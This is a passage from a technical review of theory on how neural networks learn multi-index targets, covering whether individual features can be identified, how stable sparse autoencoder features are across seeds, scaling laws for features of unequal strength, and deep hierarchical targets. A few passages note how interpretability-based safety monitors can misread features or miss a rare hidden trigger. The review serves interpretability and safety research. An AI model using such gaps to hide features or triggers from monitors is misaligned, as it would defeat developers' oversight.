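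Barzilai and Shamir's theorem covers Gaussian inputs, bounded targets and the correlation loss −y·f(x). It does not cover the cubic He₃, which is unbounded, but it does cover tanh(z₁)tanh(z₂)tanh(z₃), which requires on the order of d² examples. For two-layer networks, the width can be any fixed power of d. The argument extends to deep networks, including transformers, if the first layer is linear and much narrower than d and the gradients satisfy a regularity condition, which they assume rather than prove. These results are consistent with the positive results, which depend on reusing examples or on a loss that transforms the label.

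They also give an example where the information exponent is 1 and SGD still fails. The target is sin(u·x), where u has length √d instead of one. Two-layer networks of moderate width make essentially no progress on it for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps. The degree-one signal is nonzero but exponentially small in d.

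## When individual features can be told apart

In any multi-index model with several relevant directions, not just in the z₁z₂ example, the labels alone leave open which of those directions are the individual measurements. Let Q be any rotation of the r measurements, and define a new link function g̃(w) = g(Qᵀw). Then

$$\tilde g(QUx) = g(Q^\top QUx) = g(Ux),$$

so U and QU fit every labelled example equally well. To name individual directions, an analyst has to assume something further about the link function, the inputs or the network.

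### Two readings of one product

In practice it matters whether an analyst reads the label as z₁z₂ or as (s² − t²)/2, where s and t are the measurements along the diagonals. Suppose z₁ is how technical a text is and z₂ is how hostile it is. A hostility monitor needs u₂. A monitor built on s will respond as strongly to harmless technical writing as to hostile writing.

The AGOP has equal eigenvalues throughout the plane, so the two eigenvectors that software returns depend on sampling error and would change with a new sample. A fuller summary of the gradients would not single out a pair of directions either, because the gradients' components in the plane, z₂ and z₁, are isotropic Gaussian.

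Second derivatives do single out a pair of axes. The matrix of second derivatives of z₁z₂ has eigenvalue 1 along s and −1 along t. On Gaussian data it equals the average of y(xxᵀ − I), the kind of matrix that the estimators in the previous section use. This doesn't make s and t the real features, though. Up to scaling, there is exactly one way to write the function as a product of two linear measurements, and exactly one way to write it as a weighted sum of squares of perpendicular measurements. Nothing in the function's values favours one description over the other. And if the measurements need not be perpendicular, there are infinitely many sums of squares, because

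$$z_1z_2 = \frac{(z_1 + cz_2)^2 - (z_1 - cz_2)^2}{4c}$$

for every nonzero c.

When the AGOP's eigenvalues differ, its eigenvectors are reproducible, but they may not match the features. Take the label (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)², where v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors 45 degrees apart. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are always perpendicular, so they can't be v₁ and v₂. The leading eigenvector lies halfway between them, 22.5 degrees from each, and its eigenvalue is 34 times the other one. An analyst who kept only the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue would report a single direction that is neither v₁ nor v₂. Features in superposition cannot all be perpendicular, so any attempt to read them off as eigenvectors will have this problem.

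### What terms of higher degree add

Ren and Lee (2025), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, prove that gradient descent can recover individual directions when the link function contains the right terms. Their target is a sum of single-direction functions,

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \phi(v_k\cdot x),$$

where the vₖ are perpendicular unit vectors and the inputs are isotropic Gaussian. If φ is the second Hermite polynomial h₂, the label equals (‖Ux‖² − r)/√2. It depends only on the length of Ux, so no method can find the axes. Adding a fourth-degree term changes this. The sum of the fourth powers of the measurements is 1 at a point one unit along an axis, but 1/2 at a point one unit out and halfway between two axes.

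The information exponent and the generative exponent are both 2, with or without the fourth-degree term. They describe how hard it is to start learning, but not whether the individual directions can be recovered.

To see how training uses the two kinds of term, let mₖ be the overlap of a neuron with vₖ, and let q be the lowest degree above two that appears in φ. The average gradient pulls the neuron towards vₖ with strength

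$$2\alpha_2^2\, m_k + q\,\alpha_q^2\, m_k^{q-1} + \dots,$$

where the α are Hermite coefficients. Early in training the overlaps are tiny and the first term dominates. It multiplies all r overlaps by the same factor. The neuron therefore turns into the central subspace while the ratios between its overlaps hardly change, and at the end of this stage it points along an arbitrary mixture of the vₖ. The higher-degree term then takes over. It makes large overlaps grow faster than small ones, so the neuron turns towards whichever direction it happened to be closest to at the start. Different neurons start closest to different directions, and a network with about r neurons, up to logarithmic factors, finds them all.

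Ren and Lee prove that one-pass SGD needs about d·r^(q−1) examples for the whole process, up to logarithmic factors. Without the degree-two term, the known rate is r·d^(q−1). For d = 1,000, r = 10 and q = 4, that is a million examples instead of ten billion. The first stage needs only about d·r examples, or 10,000, so finding the axes can take far more data than finding the subspace, even when the network does both in a single run.

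The proof requires perpendicular directions of equal strength, and the learner's neurons already have the correct link function. With unequal strengths, the degree-two term would pull every neuron towards the strongest direction, the same collapse that Zhang and colleagues had to avoid by stopping early. Ren and Lee expect the result to extend to nearly perpendicular directions, but they describe the problem beyond that as hard in general.

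### Gaussian sources cannot be separated

The same ambiguity arises in independent component analysis (ICA), which uses no labels. ICA is typically used to unmix signals, such as recordings from several microphones that each pick up a different blend of the same voices. The model is x = As, where s holds the independent sources, A is an unknown mixing matrix, and x is all the analyst observes.

If the sources s are independent standard normal variables, their joint density depends only on the length of s. Any rotation Q therefore leaves their distribution unchanged, and the data x = As can be described equally well by the mixing matrix AQᵀ and the sources Qs. Forré (2026) stresses in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that this Gaussian exception is not an artefact of the proofs. Hyvärinen (2013) explains in *Independent component analysis* that when the sources are not Gaussian,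 a square, invertible mixing matrix can be recovered up to the order, sign and scale of the sources.

Hyvärinen gives an example of variables that are uncorrelated but dependent. Let x take the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with equal probability. The variance is 1/2 in every direction, so the covariance matrix does not favour any axes. The two coordinates are dependent, since one is zero exactly when the other is not. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the points become the four combinations of ±1/√2, and the coordinates are as independent as two coin flips. No other choice of axes makes them independent. A fourth-degree statistic is enough to find these axes, because the average fourth power of a coordinate is 1/2 along the original axes and 1/4 along the diagonals. In Ren and Lee's model too, second-degree information is the same for all rotations and fourth-degree information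 is not, but this information comes from the labels rather than from the inputs that ICA uses.

Sparse autoencoders also depend on structure in the inputs. A feature that is zero on most text and occasionally large has a distribution far from Gaussian. But on isotropic Gaussian vectors, rotating an autoencoder's encoder and decoder together leaves its expected loss unchanged, so the loss gives no basis for choosing one dictionary over any rotation of it. The multi-index theorems therefore assume inputs in which dictionary methods have nothing to find. Neither the theorems' positive results on Gaussian data nor the ambiguity of z₁z₂ on that data is evidence about whether a sparse autoencoder recovers a language model's features.

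ICA's guarantees also have gaps when applied to activations. Forré proves that sources stay identifiable under Gaussian noise of any covariance if no independent Gaussian part can be split off from any source and the columns of A are linearly independent. Linear independence rules out superposition, where there are more sources than measurements. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, characterise exactly when recovery remains possible in that case. But they still assume independent sources, and features of text are often related. For example, a text about chemistry is more likely than average to mention a laboratory.

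### Queries and superposition

Superposition does not prevent identification if the analyst can choose the inputs. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, considers a function

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i(v_i\cdot x),$$

where n may exceed d and each direction has its own response function σᵢ. Liu makes these assumptions:

- The angle between any two of the lines along the vᵢ is at least some fixed size.
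- Every response has bounded slope (and equals zero at zero, which is only a normalisation).
- The analyst can query any input x and receive f(x) up to a very small error.

Liu's algorithm then finds every direction whose response is not close to a straight line, to within a small error, and returns no spurious ones. It cannot determine a direction's sign, because reversing vᵢ and mirroring σᵢ leaves the function the same. The number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with d, n, the inverse of the smallest angle and the inverse of the target error.

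The method uses the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves. A function of v·x alone is constant perpendicular to v, so it contains only waves that run along v. The frequencies in the sum of n such functions therefore lie on n lines through the origin, and these lines remain separate even when n is larger than d. The algorithm estimates how much of the function lies in a thin slice of frequency space, discards slices with almost nothing in them, and narrows the others one coordinate at a time. Each estimate averages products of f at two points separated by a random displacement, so the analyst must be able to choose where to evaluate f.

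Linear responses fail because their sum is also a linear response. A response of z₁ along u₁ plus a response of z₂ along u₂ gives z₁ + z₂ = √2·s, a single linear response along the diagonal. The bounded-slope condition excludes squares, which is necessary because the identity above, with its free constant c, gives infinitely many sums of squares for the same function. The theorem does apply to functions that flatten into straight lines, so for √(1 + s²) − √(1 + t²), s and t are the only answer. Near the origin, however, this function is almost exactly (s² − t²)/2 = z₁z₂, so an analyst who queried only small inputs would see little to rule out the other readings.

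Unlike a multi-index model, Liu's function generally depends on all d dimensions of the input, so the central subspace is the whole space and recovering it gives no information. The individual directions are still identifiable, and queries make it feasible to find them. Liu cites lower bounds showing that statistical-query algorithms need time exponential in the smaller of d and n to learn such sums from randomly drawn examples.

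Interpretability researchers have query access, since they can run a layer on any activation vector. But Liu's algorithm spreads its queries over a wide Gaussian cloud that includes vectors no text would produce, and the network's behaviour there may have little to do with its behaviour on text. The directions it recovers may also not be ones that people find meaningful, even if the function determines them uniquely. A two-layer network is a sum of this form, with the neurons' input weights as the vᵢ, so the algorithm would recover the neurons. Researchers already know those weights, and they turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

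### Representation vectors and probe vectors

Liu's vᵢ are directions for reading from the input, so they are analogous to probe vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's probe vector and representation vector can be almost perpendicular even when every reading is accurate.

Their construction starts from unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, a\* and b\*, all nearly perpendicular to each other, and sets

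$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*.$$

The inner product of bᵢ with aᵢ is close to 1, and with any other aⱼ it is close to 0, which is enough to read each feature accurately. But with λ = 3, the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is only about 0.1 (an angle of 84 degrees), and the cosine between the representation vectors of two different features is about 0.9.

In such a network, an analyst should monitor with the probe vector bᵢ and steer with the representation vector aᵢ. A monitor that took the inner product of the activations with aᵢ would respond with strength 10 to feature i and 9 to every other feature. Steering with bᵢ would raise the reading of feature i by 10 and every other reading by 9.

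Garg and colleagues also show when this cannot happen. If no vector is longer than γ and every reading is accurate to within ε, the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is at least (1 − ε)/γ². In the example, the vectors have length √10, so the bound is about 0.1, and the construction just meets it. When all vectors have length at most 1 and the error goes to zero, each feature's two vectors coincide and different features become perpendicular.

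In a sparse autoencoder, the decoder's columns correspond to representation vectors and the encoder's rows to probe vectors. Training usually fixes the decoder columns at length one. If a reading is accurate, the cosine between an encoder row and its decoder column is then roughly one divided by the row's length, so only a long row can point far away from its column. In the autoencoders of *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), these cosines fell into two well-separated groups. Apart from entries that had collapsed during training, only a few had cosines below 0.1. Nearly perpendicular pairs are therefore possible but seem to be rare.

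### Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds

If activations determine a unique dictionary, two autoencoders that start from different random weights should find the same one. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem on sparse dictionaries that predicts this under strict conditions. Both dictionaries must reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active entries per example, and different combinations of k entries must always give different activations. The data must also include a particular collection of k·C(n, k)² combinations, where n is the size of the dictionary and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from it. The two dictionaries then have the same entries, up to order and scale.

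For a dictionary of 16,384 entries with 64 active at a time, the size of that collection has more than 360 digits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and much less data can be enough. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 examples from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, although the theorem would require 940,800. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97. A standard autoencoder with a sparsity penalty reached 0.63. The TopK autoencoder had the advantage of being set to the correct k and number of features, which nobody knows for a language model.

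Agreement on real activations is lower. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same entry in the other run. Two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 entries each, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their entries. Two with 131,000 entries each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other run. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, but its assigned counterpart in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to something else. A clear explanation is therefore poor evidence that an entry belongs to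 a unique decomposition.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic and report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language models. That figure is an average cosine over matched pairs, so a large minority of features could still be unmatched. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found an average best-match cosine of 0.79 in dictionaries where about 64 per cent of entries had a match in both of the other two runs.

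In the most detailed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5 per cent. They also compared types of autoencoder on the same layer. The explained variance in the table is the share of variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

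| Autoencoder | Active entries per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The sparsity-penalty type is the most stable here, as Paulo and Belrose also found, although it did worse in Song and colleagues' synthetic test. At about the same explained variance, it was more stable than TopK but needed almost three times as many active entries. Longer training reduced the unstable fraction in the main TopK setting, but the fraction levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

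The unstable entries could be noise, or they could be different axes for the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the second explanation on artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 8 of them active at a time. Of these features, 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the generic features in nearly every run, but entries for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The uniqueness theorem does not apply in this case, because any two non-parallel vectors in a plane can be combined to produce any other vector in it, so different sets of active entries can produce the same activations. Curved representations might have a similar effect, because autoencoders can spread one curved concept over a group of entries, as Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture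 Concept Manifolds?*.

In GPT-2, the unstable entries occupied a smaller region than the stable ones, and the region was similar from run to run. But its effective dimension was 59 to 65 per cent of that of the whole activation space, against about 80 per cent for the stable entries. The region therefore has far more dimensions than a plane, and knowing it narrows an analyst's search very little. Gerasimov and colleagues say that rotation within a shared subspace is a sufficient mechanism but may not explain every unstable entry.

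Lim and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of the rotation account, in which most of the instability comes from many features sharing a very small subspace, as in the artificial case. In TopK autoencoders on Pythia 70M, entries with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more stable, and this crowding was the best single predictor of stability among the six they tried. They had expected crowded entries to be less stable, since a crowded region offers more room to rotate. Matched entries were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had correlations of at most 0.03. This suggests that crowded entries did not find matches merely because many directions lie nearby.

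In their results, the share of stable entries also fell as sparsity decreased, from about 64 per cent with 64 active entries to 56 per cent with 128 and 3 per cent with 256. The uniqueness theorem requires any 2k dictionary vectors to be linearly independent, where k is the number of active entries. Because the activations have 512 dimensions, this is impossible once k exceeds 256, so the sharp drop occurs at the largest k for which the condition can hold. This limit is probably not the only cause, since 69 per cent of the entries in the largest setting never became active. But even among the entries that did, only about 16 per cent were stable.

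*Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the autoencoder's separate encoder and decoder, which can rotate relative to each other. Forcing the inner product of each encoder row with its decoder column to equal 1 made dictionaries from different seeds more alike on Gemma 2 2B. This constraint alone does not make the row and column parallel, since the construction of Garg and colleagues also nearly satisfies it.

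Stability carries information that automatic explanations lack. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the fraction of stable entries collapsed, although automatic explanations of the entries could still score highly. In the trained model, removing stable entries damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But these effects are averages over ordinary text, where unstable entries were active on only 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Unstable entries could still have a large effect on the rare inputs that matter for a safety analysis.

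These experiments vary only the autoencoder's starting weights. They use the same language model in every run, and Lim and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose also kept the data in the same order, which probably makes dictionaries easier to match. Lim and colleagues add that two entries can be active on the same tokens without playing the same causal role in the model, and they did not intervene on the model to test for this.

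## Models with many features and several layers

Most of the theorems above concern a single hidden layer and a small, fixed number r of relevant directions. Since 2025, theorists have analysed targets in which r grows with d and the directions differ widely in strength, and some targets that need more than one hidden layer.

### Directions of unequal strength

The usual target is a sum of single-direction functions,

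$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} a_i\, g(u_i\cdot x), \qquad a_i \propto i^{-\beta},$$

where the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors and the inputs are isotropic Gaussian. The coefficient aᵢ is the strength of direction i, and its square is proportional to the direction's share of the label's variance. If β = 1 and there are many directions, the strongest accounts for 61 per cent of the variance, the first ten for 94 per cent, and the thousandth for 0.00006 per cent. When β is above 1/2, the squares have a finite sum however many directions there are, so a learner can reach a small error by finding only the strongest ones.

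A rough calculation gives the number of examples needed to detect each direction. In a label-weighted matrix of the kind used for power iteration, direction i has an eigenvalue proportional to aᵢ, while noise contributes eigenvalues of size about √(d/n). Direction i can be detected once aᵢ exceeds the noise, which requires n to be about d/aᵢ², or d·i^(2β). n examples are therefore enough to detect about (n/d)^(1/(2β)) directions.

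*Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) proves this rate when β is above 1/2 and the link functions are even with a degree-two Hermite component. The optimal Bayesian estimator has the same rate, and a simple spectral method achieves it without knowing the link functions. The proof first lets d grow with r fixed, then considers large r.

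### A smooth loss curve from sharp transitions

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, worked out how one-pass SGD learns such a target when the link function is even and has an information exponent above 2. Take a single direction of strength a with the link h₄, and ignore sampling noise. While the overlap m between a neuron and the direction is small, m² grows at a rate of about 8am⁴, so

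$$m^2(t) \approx \frac{1}{1/m^2(0) - 8at}.$$

The denominator reaches zero at time 1/(8a·m²(0)). In 1,000 dimensions, m² starts at about 0.001. It has only doubled halfway to that time, then reaches 0.01 after 90 per cent of the time and 0.1 after 99 per cent. The neuron then aligns with the direction almost at once, and the loss drops by an amount proportional to a².

With many directions, the waiting time for direction i is proportional to 1/aᵢ, and therefore to i^β. The loss curve is a staircase with one step per direction. Once the network has learned the first i directions, the remaining error is proportional to

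$$\sum_{j>i} j^{-2\beta} \approx \frac{i^{1-2\beta}}{2\beta-1}.$$

Since i grows as t^(1/β), the error falls as t^((1−2β)/β), which is 1/t for β = 1. The steps soon become too small to see, because learning the thousandth direction lowers the loss by only about a thousandth of its value at that point. The loss curve can therefore look smooth even if the network learns each feature abruptly. A developer who watched only the loss would not notice when the network learned a particular weak feature.

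This calculation treats the directions as separate problems, and Ren and colleagues prove that they are nearly separate. The weights start out so small that the neurons barely affect one another. Once a neuron has fitted a direction, that part of the target drops out of the error and no longer attracts other neurons. Power iteration on the initial gradients lacks this correction, so it has to stop early. The proof requires r to be at most a small power of d. In simulations with 1,024 directions in 2,048 dimensions, which used exact average gradients instead of samples, the loss fell with compute at roughly the predicted rate.

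As a direction gets weaker, the amount of data needed to find it grows faster than the training time, because SGD also needs a smaller step size to keep noise from overwhelming the signal. The number of examples grows as 1/aᵢ², so a direction ten times weaker needs a hundred times as much data. This is on top of the factor d^(k−1) that one-pass SGD requires for an information exponent of k.

Quadratic link functions are harder to analyse because the directions interact during training. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) still obtain the same staircase in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, with direction i appearing at a time proportional to 1/aᵢ. If β is above 1/2, about d examples (up to logarithmic factors) bring the error close to the minimum for a network of fixed width. If β is below 1/2, the error stays large until the network has found a constant fraction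 of all r directions, and about d·r^(1+β) examples are enough.

They measure how much of each uᵢ lies in the span of all the network's weight vectors. A match with individual neurons would mean little, since rotating the neurons among themselves leaves a quadratic network's output unchanged. They also assume that the directions are perpendicular, which loses no generality because any weighted sum of squares can be rewritten with perpendicular directions. This assumption doesn't affect predictions of the loss, but it matters for identifying features, because if the original directions overlapped, the eigenvectors need not match them.

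### How many directions the data support

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, make the number of directions proportional to d and ask which of them any method could recover. They call the directions features. Direction i is recoverable if

$$\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{a_i^2}{\Delta + \varepsilon} > \lambda,$$

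where Δ is the variance of the noise in the labels, ε is the remaining prediction error, and λ is a constant that depends on the link function. As n grows, the directions cross this threshold one after another, and the best achievable overlap with each jumps from zero to a substantial value.

With power-law strengths and β above 1/2, the number of recoverable directions grows as (n/d)^(1/(2β)) until it reaches the total. For β = 1, this is the square root of n/d. In 1,000 dimensions, ten million examples (n/d = 10⁴) would then give about 100 directions, up to constants, and a billion examples (n/d = 10⁶) would give about 1,000. For β = 2, the same amounts of data would give only about 10 and 30 directions.

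A learner gains no information about the directions below the threshold, and their combined contribution acts like additional noise in the labels. Nguyen and Barbier argue that the best achievable error is the same as for a smaller target with only the recoverable directions and this added noise.

Nguyen and Barbier's derivation uses a heuristic from statistical physics and is not a proof. Their sampling experiments agree with the predicted overlaps, but each run starts from the true values of the directions that the theory counts as recoverable, so the experiments do not test that count. The analysis also excludes link functions with a degree-two component, which Defilippis and colleagues cover. The exponent is more credible because two different methods give the same value for complementary classes of functions. The power law is an assumption, which Nguyen and Barbier motivate with the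 frequency spectra of natural images and the frequencies of words. They acknowledge that neither directly measures how important features are.

Ordinary networks were also trained with the Adam optimiser on a target with 100 directions in 200 dimensions. When data were limited, networks narrower than the target had lower test error than networks of full width, which overfitted directions for which there was too little data. Even with enough data for every direction, the networks failed to learn roughly the weakest 5 per cent of directions. The experiments don't show whether this is a limit of Adam or a result of the training settings.

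### Choosing a cut-off

An analyst who computes an AGOP or a label-weighted matrix has to decide how many eigenvectors to keep. The eigenvalues drop sharply after the last direction when a few directions are about equally strong, but not when the strengths follow a power law. For the power-law case, Defilippis and colleagues use a gap that noise creates. They sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and stop where the spacing between neighbours falls below a constant divided by √d, because noise eigenvalues are packed more closely together than those of detectable directions. This rule requires no knowledge of the target, but the rank it returns is only the number of directions that can be detected from n examples, which may be far below the number that exist.

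Another common rule is to keep enough eigenvectors to account for a fixed share of the sum of the eigenvalues, such as 99 per cent. Suppose a network has learned 1,000 directions with β = 1, and the link function has no degree-one component. The AGOP's eigenvalues are then proportional to 1/i², and the first 57 account for 99 per cent of their sum, so the analyst would discard 943 directions that the network uses.

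Keeping every eigenvector is not a good solution either. A network wider than its data can support also has weights along directions that merely fit noise, and the size of an eigenvalue may not distinguish these from weak relevant directions. The eigenvalues also may not follow the order of the directions' strengths. Defilippis and colleagues point out that the threshold for each direction depends on its link function as well as its strength, so a weaker direction can emerge first. For some link functions, weak directions are also much harder to find. For example, with h₄ and n proportional to d, the best first-order iterative method needs on the order of d·i^(4β) examples for direction i. A direction ten times weaker then needs ten thousand times as much data.

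In all these models, the strength of a direction reflects its average contribution to the training label, which need not be related to the harm it could cause. If a weak feature that matters for safety was below the threshold during training, the network has not learned it. This is reassuring if the feature would lead to unwanted behaviour, but a problem if the developer was relying on the network to recognise, say, a rare kind of dangerous request. If the feature was above the threshold, the network can use it, but its eigenvalue is among the smallest, which an analyst is most likely to discard. An analyst who estimates directions from labelled examples will also usually have far less data than was used in training. With β = 1, a hundredth of the data reveals only a tenth of the directions.

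Rare features take more examples to find than these formulas predict. The hidden trigger from earlier contributes about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the label's variance. Finding it in 1,000 dimensions should take about 5 × 10¹⁰ examples under the rule n ≈ d/a², but the simple averaging estimator needed around 10¹⁶. The rule assumes that all directions have similar link functions and differ mainly in scale, but a function that is zero on nearly all inputs correlates with low-degree polynomials much more weakly than its variance suggests.

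### Two hidden layers

Nguyen and Barbier also analyse a target that has two hidden layers of its own:

$$y = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma\big(w_j\cdot\sigma(Wx)\big) + \text{noise}.$$

The widths of both layers are proportional to d. The matrix W contains the first-layer weights, each wⱼ contains the weights of one second-layer unit, and aⱼ is that unit's strength.

The strongest direction in a one-layer target with β above 1/2 can be recovered from on the order of d examples. No method can recover any part of the two-layer target until n is on the order of d², whatever the strengths. At that point, the entire first layer and the strongest second-layer units become recoverable in a single jump.

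Both layers are learned in the same jump because neither can be learned without the other. The second layer's inputs are unknown until the first layer is learned, and the labels carry no usable information about the first layer while every second-layer unit is unknown. Each second-layer unit also mixes all the first-layer units, so no row of W matters more than another, and the learner has to estimate roughly d² weights at once.

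About d^(1/(2β)) second-layer units appear in the jump. For d = 1,000 and β = 1, roughly 30 units appear at about a million examples. The rest follow one by one, and their number grows according to the one-layer formula with d replaced by the width of the first layer. The jump removes most of the error, and each later unit removes only about 1/d of what remains.

These results are also heuristic. They assume that the activation function has no Hermite components of degree two or lower. The simulations again start close to the true weights, so they do not test where the jump occurs.

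If real networks behaved like this, the central subspace would be a poor target for interpretability. The label depends on all of Wx, so the central subspace has dimension proportional to d and may be the whole input space. Only the second-layer units differ in strength, and they are nonlinear functions of the input. An analyst would have to look for the directions wⱼ in the first layer's activations, since an AGOP in input space would hardly narrow the search.

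### Hierarchical targets

Multi-index targets with a few directions are of little use for studying depth, because two-layer networks already learn many of them efficiently. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) therefore introduces single-index and multi-index Gaussian hierarchical targets, abbreviated SIGHT and MIGHT, which compute the label in stages. Deep networks trained by gradient descent can learn them from drastically fewer examples than any shallow model, as *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) summarises the result. (Defilippis and colleagues also call their targets hierarchical, but mean only that the directions are ordered by strength.)

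*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) uses a related target that shows where the saving comes from. The target's first stage computes about √d hidden variables, each a random quadratic function of the input. The second stage combines these variables into a single number with another random quadratic function. The label is the hyperbolic tangent of that number.

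The simplest informative part of this label has degree four in the original input. A kernel method with fixed features needs on the order of d⁴ examples to learn it, or 10⁸ for d = 100. A method that first finds the hidden variables needs somewhat more than d^2.5, or 10⁵. It then has to solve only a quadratic problem in about ten variables. In simulations with 80 to 140 input dimensions, the error fell at about the predicted number of examples, as the overlap with the true hidden variables rose.

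Depth gives this advantage only under a condition that Dandi and colleagues call low-degree compositionality. Given what the earlier stages have computed, the next stage must be detectable from low-degree correlations with the label.

Dandi and colleagues argue that Recursive Feature Machines would not achieve this reduction in the number of examples needed. These methods must fit a predictor before computing its AGOP, and the gradients of a predictor that has not yet learned anything do not reveal the relevant structure. Their calculation suggests that such a method would still need on the order of d⁴ examples for the hierarchical target.

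*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) combines the hierarchy with a power law by giving hidden variable i a weight proportional to i^(−β) in the second stage. If each hidden variable is a polynomial of degree q and β is above 1/2, the paper's spectral method recovers variable i from about d^q·i^(2β) examples and provably fails with substantially fewer. This number of examples follows the one-layer rule with d replaced by d^q, roughly the number of different degree-q terms in d inputs.

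The table gives the number of examples needed to recover the i-th strongest direction, second-layer unit or hidden variable when d = 1,000 and β = 1. The numbers leave out constants, and the first layer of the two-layer target has width d.

| Target | i = 1 | i = 10 | i = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 10³ | 10⁵ | 10⁷ |
| Two hidden layers, every unit mixing all units below (Nguyen and Barbier) | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁷ |
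| Quadratic hidden variables with individual weights (Wortsman Zurich and colleagues) | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |

Whether a learner acquires first-layer structure gradually or all at once depends on more than depth. In the target of Wortsman Zurich and colleagues, each hidden variable has its own weight in the second stage, so strong variables can emerge before weak ones. In Nguyen and Barbier's target, the second layer mixes all the first-layer units, which removes any such order. It is not known which target a language model resembles more closely.

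Wortsman Zurich and colleagues also tested their predictions in 400 dimensions. The hidden variables emerged in the predicted order, although the transitions were gradual instead of sharp. The theorem concerns individual eigenvectors, but the experiment measured how much of each true direction lay in the span of all the recovered directions, which is a weaker measure. Their theory also assumes that the form of the hierarchy is supplied to the method in advance.

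### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Dandi and colleagues propose a method that does not need to know the hierarchy, Neural Low-Degree Filtering or Neural LoFi. It is a simplified stand-in for gradient descent in a deep network, and builds the layers one at a time without backpropagation. Let z(x) be the current representation of an input, which at the start is just x, and shift the labels so that their average is zero. Each layer then takes four steps:

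1. Average y·z(x) over the data to get a vector of linear correlations with the label, and average y·z(x)z(x)ᵀ to get the label-weighted moment matrix Ĉ.
2. Keep the vector, scaled to length one, and the k eigenvectors of Ĉ whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.
3. Project z(x) onto these vectors, which reduces it to k + 1 numbers.
4. Multiply these numbers by a random matrix and apply a nonlinear function. This "lift" produces the next, wider representation z(x).

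After the last layer, a linear or logistic model predicts the label from z(x). For the running example y = z₁z₂, the first layer keeps the right plane but represents it by the diagonals s and t instead of u₁ and u₂. The lift creates many nonlinear functions of random mixtures of s and t, and the final model can reconstruct the product z₁z₂ from these functions.

These steps approximate gradient descent when the initial weights are tiny and each layer's weights are much smaller than the previous layer's. The early change in a neuron's weights w is then a multiple of the correlation vector plus a multiple of Ĉw, so each layer performs a form of power iteration. The coefficient of Ĉw has a random sign for each neuron, so large negative eigenvalues matter as much as large positive ones. Gradient descent amplifies the eigenvectors by different amounts, whereas Neural LoFi either keeps or discards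 each one.

The method uses only first- and second-degree correlations with the unmodified label, so its first layer gets no signal from the target z₁z₂z₃, although transforming the label makes it easy to learn. Dandi and colleagues suggest a version with several passes as future work.

A test of the method used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs, with the task of distinguishing animals from vehicles. A fully connected version of the method predicted better than ridge regression and better than a network with fixed random features. Keeping more eigenvectors did not always improve the predictions. The best number to keep stayed the same or increased as the number of images grew, which is consistent with the idea that more data support more directions. A cut-off tuned for prediction may therefore remove weak directions that a safety analyst would want to keep.

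Neural LoFi matched or outperformed gradient descent when there were few images, and early in training when there were more. Gradient descent overtook it with enough images and training steps. Standard backpropagation overtook Neural LoFi with less data and fewer steps than training one layer at a time did.

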